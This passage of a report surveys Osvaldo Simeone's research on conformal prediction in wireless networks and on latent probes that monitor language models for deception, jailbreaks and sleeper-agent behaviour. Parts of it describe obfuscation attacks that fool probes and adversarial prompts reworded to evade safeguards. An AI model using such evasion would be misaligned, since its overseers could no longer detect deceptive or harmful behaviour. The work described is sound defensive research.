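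Simeone's group also won two paper awards that year. In June, a workshop on learning and compression at the IEEE International Symposium on Information Theory gave its best paper prize to *Online conformal compression for zero-delay communication with distortion guarantees*, by Unnikrishnan Ganesan, Giuseppe Durisi, Zecchin, Petar Popovski and Simeone. Durisi (2025) explains in *Best paper at ISIT 2025 workshop* that the sender and receiver have the same pre-trained predictor, which could be a language model. The method uses online conformal prediction to compress a sequence while controlling the distortion. Simeone also shared a Best Paper Award at ICC, an IEEE communications conference. *NCAirFL*, on training a shared model over radio links, was probably the winning paper, since it is the only one of his that the dblp bibliography lists in the main ICC 2025 proceedings.

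### Limits of the guarantee

Coverage of 90% is an average over all inputs. If a model's prediction sets contain the true answer for 95% of cases in a group that makes up four fifths of the data, and for 70% in the remaining fifth, overall coverage is still 90%, which overstates coverage for the smaller group. Simeone and Romano acknowledge this and point to a proof that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without strong assumptions about the data.

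In *Localized Adaptive Risk Control*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, Zecchin and Simeone adjust a model's confidence after each observation, but only for inputs similar to the one observed. They tested the method on a base station that selects radio beams to give a strong enough signal across an area. The standard method met its target on average but made communication impossible in large parts of the area. The localised method gave a more even signal. Its local guarantee holds only in the long run, so it offers less protection to a group with few observations.

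The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases and a 90% target, the coverage from one set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. In a test on finding tumours in medical images, Huang required a limit on missed tumour areas in the worst cases to hold for at least 80% of possible calibration sets. Huang's method met this requirement, but an earlier method that controlled the risk only on average did not.

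Exchangeability is a more serious difficulty in wireless networks, where traffic and channels change constantly. Simeone and Romano give a bound on the damage for independent data. If each calibration case i has a weight wᵢ in computing the threshold, then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ wᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, which means the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. If the weights sum to 1, every distance is 0.05 and the target is 90%, the formula guarantees only 80%. Engineers can give recent cases more weight, since these are likely to resemble the new one. But they rarely know the distances, so the bound is more useful for designing a method than for certifying a system. Online conformal prediction does not need the assumption, but it requires the true answer after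 each prediction and gives no guarantee for any particular moment.

The last common objection is that the sets can be too large to use. A set with all eight symbols always contains the right one but doesn't help a receiver identify it. In a 2024 paper, Zecchin, Park, Simeone and Fredrik Hellström derived a bound on the average size of the sets. As the calibration data grow, the bound quickly approaches a level that depends on the coverage target, the amount of training data and how well the model performs on new cases. This supports the common practice of using more of the data for training than for calibration. Huang proposed a cascade for devices that can run only a weak model. The device handles the inputs on which its model is likely to agree with a larger model in the cloud, and sends the rest to the cloud.

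*Post-Hoc Conformal Prediction for Reliable Wireless Communications* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, including Simeone, 2026) reverses the usual procedure by fixing the size of the set first and then estimating the probability that it misses the right answer. This is useful when the size is limited, as when a base station has time to try only four beams. The estimate can be wrong for a single input, but it is guaranteed not to understate the risk on average, in the sense that the ratio of misses to estimated risk averages at most 1. The guarantee held in tests on detecting interference, locating nearby users and identifying beams, and the estimates were about as accurate as those from the model's own probabilities, which have no guarantee. The estimated risk may still be too high for a safety-critical link.

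### CONTRACT: error bars for wireless networks

In June 2025 the European Research Council awarded Simeone an Advanced grant, which is for established scientists, for a project called CONTRACT. These grants are worth up to €2.5 million over five years, but the announcement doesn't list the amount of his. The project is about the AI programs, or "apps", that operators are adding to mobile networks to manage traffic and connections. According to CORDIS, most of these apps are black boxes, and research on them follows a "train-and-deploy" approach that provides no reliability guarantees.

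CONTRACT will add guarantees at two stages. Before deployment, it will calibrate trained apps by choosing their hyperparameters, accounting for traffic and connection conditions. Once the apps are running, it will monitor the network's performance indicators, such as data rate and delay, and check for conflicts between apps running at the same time. *King's researchers awarded prestigious European Research Council Advanced Grants* (King's College London, 2025) describes the result as a form of "error bars", which allow a network to detect when an AI prediction may be wrong and adapt.

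Testing every bad setting on a live network would be unsafe, so CONTRACT will also use data from a digital twin, a simulator of the network. Like a language model's judgments, simulated data are plentiful but may be biased, so the project will combine them with real measurements through prediction-powered inference.

Simeone said the project was about turning AI "from a reliability risk into a reliability asset". He wanted to bring "formal, mathematical guarantees into systems that people depend on every day".

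One early result supported by the grant concerns what operators should monitor. In *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning*, Chen, Giustini and colleagues (2026) set out to learn readable rules that predict from network measurements whether users will be satisfied. For example, a rule might require delay to stay below 100 milliseconds at all times and the data rate to exceed 50 megabits per second at least once in every six time slots. An engineer can check such a rule against experience, which is hard to do with a neural network.

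Their method generates candidate rules one at a time, rejects those that are too complicated or too similar to rules already accepted, and uses Learn-Then-Test to decide when to stop. With high probability, the final set contains at least one rule that reaches the target accuracy. The guarantee does not identify which rule that is, so the method makes its final prediction by comparing how closely the accepted rules agree. In tests on a simulated mobile game and on measurements from an experimental network, Chen and colleagues kept the risk of failure below the chosen level.

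## Northeastern University London and the monitoring of language models, from 2025

Simeone and Rajendran moved together from King's to Northeastern University London, where they lead the London hub of INSI. The hub was due to launch in January 2026, according to the university's *Intelligent Networked Systems Institute London*. Northeastern Global News' *New London tech hub at Northeastern wants to make AI technology faster* reported that the two professors were two weeks into the job at the launch event, so they probably started around the turn of the year.

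Northeastern founded the institute in Boston in 2019 as the Institute for the Wireless Internet of Things. It has 225 members, and London is its first research office outside the United States. Simeone said he had wanted to work with its director, Tommaso Melodia, "for a while" and saw the new branch as a great opportunity. He contacted Rajendran almost immediately. He described himself as "more of a theoretician" and said Rajendran makes his ideas work in practice.

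They began with a team of about 20 researchers. Simeone named two missions for the hub, "developing reliable AI" and "emerging computing for our times". The first includes CONTRACT, which was due to start in February, and a project on detecting misbehaviour in large language models. The second includes the ARIA project on cheaper training. Rajendran said it aimed to cut the cost by a factor of "one hundred or so", well below the factor of a thousand that King's had announced in 2024.

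Simeone's visiting post at Aalborg is in the Connectivity Section of its Department of Electronic Systems, according to Northeastern University London. King's also lists him as a visiting professor.

### Latent probes

The language model project began at King's before Simeone moved. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy, a US non-profit funder now called Coefficient Giving, awarded it £300,000. Nicola Paoletti of the Department of Informatics at King's is the principal investigator, and Simeone works with him. King's College London's *Project to verify AI models with confidence awarded major grant* (2025) describes the goal as detecting biased, deceptive or harmful behaviour and quantifying the confidence in each detection.

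Developers often use a second model to check the text that a language model produces. Judging text is hard, so the second model must be large, which makes its decisions difficult to explain. A latent probe is a simple classifier that instead uses the language model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes a prompt.

To build one, an engineer collects labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies, and runs them through the language model. At a chosen layer, the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, or vector. The engineer averages these into a single vector h for each example and trains the probe to separate the two classes with a formula such as

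score = σ(w·h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the offset b, and the function σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The language model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It can also raise an alarm before any harmful text appears.

This simplicity has drawbacks. A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may be an irrelevant cue. If most of the deceptive examples were about money, for instance, the probe might learn to detect that topic rather than deception. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, by Pona, Kazemi and colleagues including Simeone and Paoletti (2026), also points to poor calibration and to obfuscation attacks, in which an attacker disguises the activations so that the probe detects nothing unusual.

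### From a score to a range

The project applies conformal prediction to the probe. An ordinary probe might give a reply a deception score of 0.6. A conformal probe gives a range, say 0.45 to 0.75, that contains the true score with a chosen probability. In the simplest version, the probe's errors on the calibration cases set the same margin for every input, here 0.15 on either side. More refined versions give wider ranges to inputs for which the probe's score is less certain. An operator with an alarm limit of 0.5 could send this reply for review because its range extends to both sides of the limit.

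The guarantee is relative to the labels. If people mislabel deceptive replies as honest in the calibration data, the range will reproduce their mistake.

An attack also breaks exchangeability, because the attacker chooses inputs unlike the calibration cases. Paoletti and his collaborators had already developed a remedy for other neural networks, called verifiably robust conformal prediction. It assumes a limit on how far an attacker can alter the input. For each answer, a verification program calculates the lowest error score the original input could have produced, given that limit. The prediction set keeps every answer whose lowest score is under the threshold.

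In *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, a talk at Oxford, Paoletti (2025) gave an example in which an altered image has error scores of 0.86, 0.91 and 0.28 for three possible classes. With a threshold of 0.75, the ordinary set contains only the third class. The verifier calculates that the scores could have been as low as 0.23, 0.79 and 0.12, so the robust set contains the first and third. If the first class is the true one, the attack makes the ordinary set miss it, but the robust set still includes it. The drawback is that robust sets are larger, and their guarantee no longer holds if the attacker exceeds the assumed limit.

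The grant funds extending this method to probes on language models, with the limit applied to changes in the activations. Paoletti said in November 2025 that the project was at an early stage. The planned tests include deception, attempts to break a model's guardrails, and "sleeper agents", which are models that turn malicious after a trigger. Paoletti connected the work to policy, asking how policymakers could legislate on such behaviour "with confidence" without a reliable way to detect it.

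### When to call a stronger model

A probe that needs little compute can screen every input and pass some to a slower, more capable model, which Pona and colleagues call the expert. An earlier method by Alex McKenzie and colleagues collected inputs in batches and passed on a fixed number from each batch, choosing those the probe was least certain about. But the expert may do no better than the probe on these, and the probe may be confidently wrong about others.

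Pona and colleagues therefore trained a second probe to predict how much the expert would help:

v = P_expert(y|x) − P_probe(y|x)

Here y is the correct label for the input x, and each P is the probability that the expert or the first probe gives to that label. One test input was a medical query about a wrist scan, labelled low-stakes. The first probe correctly gave it a score of 0.05, but the expert wrongly scored it near 1, so v was −0.95. The older method called the expert. The second probe predicted a v of −0.66, and the new method kept the first probe's score.

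The system calls the expert whenever the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, which Learn-Then-Test sets in advance. The operator can choose to guarantee either a maximum share of expert calls or a minimum accuracy, and the method tries to optimize the other. It decides on each input as it arrives, without waiting for a batch.

The tests measured how well the methods recognised high-stakes conversations in four data sets, which covered online harm, clinical notes, doctor–patient dialogue and the use of software tools. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, and the expert was the much larger Gemma-3-27B. With expert calls limited to 35% of inputs, the new method was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the older one. With an expert that did worse overall than the probe, the advantage was 6.6 points, and the new method called the expert on only about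 35% of inputs even when it was allowed more.

For the accuracy guarantee, Pona and colleagues required at least 80% accuracy with no more than a 10% chance of falling short. Over 500 random divisions of the data, the method fell short in 5.6% of trials. A simpler procedure, which accepted any threshold that looked good enough on the same data, fell short in 43.6%. But the method called the expert more often, on 45% of inputs on average compared with 21% for the simpler procedure, and in about a third of trials it could not certify any threshold.

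The second probe's predictions correlated only weakly with the strong expert's actual benefit (rank correlation 0.33). The probe was also trained on examples from the same four data sets, so its performance on unfamiliar kinds of input is untested.

### Learning without feedback

Once such a system is running, a person or a stronger model may supply the correct label for an input that the probe passes on, but the system gets no feedback on the inputs that the probe handles alone. Online conformal prediction normally relies on that feedback, so it cannot be used unchanged in this setting.

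Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), who include Simeone and Paoletti, address this in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*. In each round, their algorithm, OCPQ (online conformal prediction with queries), either outputs a set of possible labels or requests the true label. It can't do both, so it gets no feedback on the sets it outputs.

The set contains every label whose probability is within m of the most probable label's. If a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then m = 0 gives the first label alone, m = 0.25 gives the first two and m = 1 gives all three. The algorithm has to learn which value of m to use from a fixed list M. It judges each value by a reward:

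R = 1 − m(1 − β) if the set contains the true label, and 0 if it does not

The user chooses β between 0 and 1. With β = 0.75, a correct set with m = 0 earns 1, while the set of all labels always earns 0.75. A query earns nothing.

The algorithm keeps a running total Z for each value of m. In each round, it queries the true label with a small probability ε. It can then calculate the reward R that each value of m would have received, and it adds 1 − (1 − R)/ε to that value's total. In the other rounds, it picks a value of m at random, with probability proportional to exp(ηZ), outputs the corresponding set and adds 1 to every total. The learning rate η controls how strongly the algorithm favours the values with the highest totals.

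These updates give the right total on average. Suppose ε is 0.01 and some value of m would earn 0.9 in every round. Over 100 rounds, its total typically rises by 1 in 99 rounds and falls by 9 in the other, since 1 − 0.1/0.01 = −9. The sum is 90, or 0.9 per round.

### The bounds

Regret is the difference between the reward of the best single value of m, chosen with hindsight, and the reward the algorithm collects. Over T rounds, Skalse and colleagues proved that the expected regret is at most

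ln|M|/η + εT + (η/ε)T

The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start which value is best, the second is the reward lost to queries, and the third comes from the noise in the estimates. Setting ε = T^(−1/3) and η = T^(−2/3)√(ln|M|) balances them and gives

regret ≤ T^(2/3) (2√(ln|M|) + 1)

Over a million rounds with 100 values of m, the algorithm queries in about 10,000 rounds (1%), and its expected regret is at most about 53,000 (10,000 × 5.29). No algorithm can make the worst-case regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3), except when β = 1.

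A bound on coverage follows in a few steps. The set of all labels earns β in every round, so the best single value earns at least βT. The algorithm therefore earns at least βT minus its regret. Since it earns at most 1 in a round, and only when its set contains the true label, the number of such rounds is at least as large as its total reward. Dividing by T gives

expected coverage ≥ β − (2√(ln|M|) + 1)/T^(1/3)

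In the example, the guaranteed coverage is β − 0.053, so a user who wants a guarantee of 90% must set β to about 0.953. One percentage point of the 0.053 comes directly from the queries, because each counts as a miss. A high β also makes the algorithm less likely to choose a single label over the full set. At 0.953, it chooses the most probable label over the full set only if that label is right more than 95.3% of the time.

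Actual coverage is often higher than the bound, so the sets are larger than necessary. An adaptive version estimates coverage from the queries and adjusts β at intervals. If the target is 80% and coverage so far is 90%, it sets β to 0.70 for the next period. Skalse and colleagues used generative AI tools to prove this version's guarantee and several supporting results, then checked and simplified the proofs.

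### Tests on images and unsafe prompts

The first experiments tested image classifiers on data that differed from their training data, such as corrupted images. Coverage stayed above both the theoretical bound and the classifier's accuracy, and the adaptive version came closer to the target. The algorithm recovered quickly when the images switched abruptly from clean to corrupted.

The safety experiment used WildGuardMix, a public collection of ordinary prompts to language models and adversarial rewrites, which are worded to evade a safeguard. Skalse and colleagues trained a small text classifier, DistilBERT, on 10,719 ordinary prompts to assign each prompt to one of 14 classes, one safe and 13 for different risks. On a separate test set, its accuracy was 79% for ordinary prompts and 59% for adversarial ones.

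They then ran OCPQ ten times on 8,584 ordinary and 6,404 adversarial prompts, querying about 5% of each stream. On the adversarial stream with β = 0.75, increasing the number of available thresholds from 8 to 64 cut the average set size from 5.75 labels to 2.99 and lowered coverage from 77.6% to 72.1%. Adding more thresholds made little difference. Excluding the queries, about 76% of the sets contained the true label. The formula guarantees only about 48% with 64 thresholds and a stream this short.

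For comparison, Skalse and colleagues ran the online method of Gibbs and Candès, which receives the true label after every prediction. As expected, it gave smaller sets at similar coverage, but they found the gap "surprisingly small" given how much less information OCPQ receives.

The classifier in this experiment reads the text of the prompt, so the method has not yet been tried on a latent probe. A set containing both the safe class and a risk class does not settle whether to block the prompt. The theory also assumes that every query returns the correct label, but a stronger model can be wrong, as in the wrist scan example.

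The proofs also assume that the data stream is fixed in advance. An attacker may know the classifier, the algorithm and the coverage target, but may not adapt the next prompt to what the system does. Someone who rewords a request after each refusal violates this assumption. Skalse and colleagues suggest such adaptive attackers as a topic for future work.

### Public statements on AI safety

Simeone spoke most directly about misbehaving AI in the launch interview with Northeastern Global News. He said language models may be "trying to cheat or jailbreak" and that his team puts probes inside a model to find out when it is "reasoning or going in directions it isn't supposed to".

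Simeone's earlier statements treat reliability as an engineering requirement. He gave his inaugural lecture in October 2024. The abstract for a March 2025 talk, published by NYU (2025), called for a shift in engineering and science "toward energy-efficient and reliable computing". It proposed designing brain-inspired and quantum hardware together with statistical methods that ensure reliability. In *Conformal Calibration*, Simeone, Park and Zecchin (2025) expected AI to transform telecommunications but were concerned about the reliability of black-box models.

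*Learning to learn how to calibrate*, a 2022 post on the kclip blog of his lab at King's College London, says that reliable AI should "know when it knows" and "know when it does not know". Students and postdoctoral researchers also write for the blog, so the wording may not be his. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, or about regulation or timelines beyond the brief remarks in his 2022 textbook.
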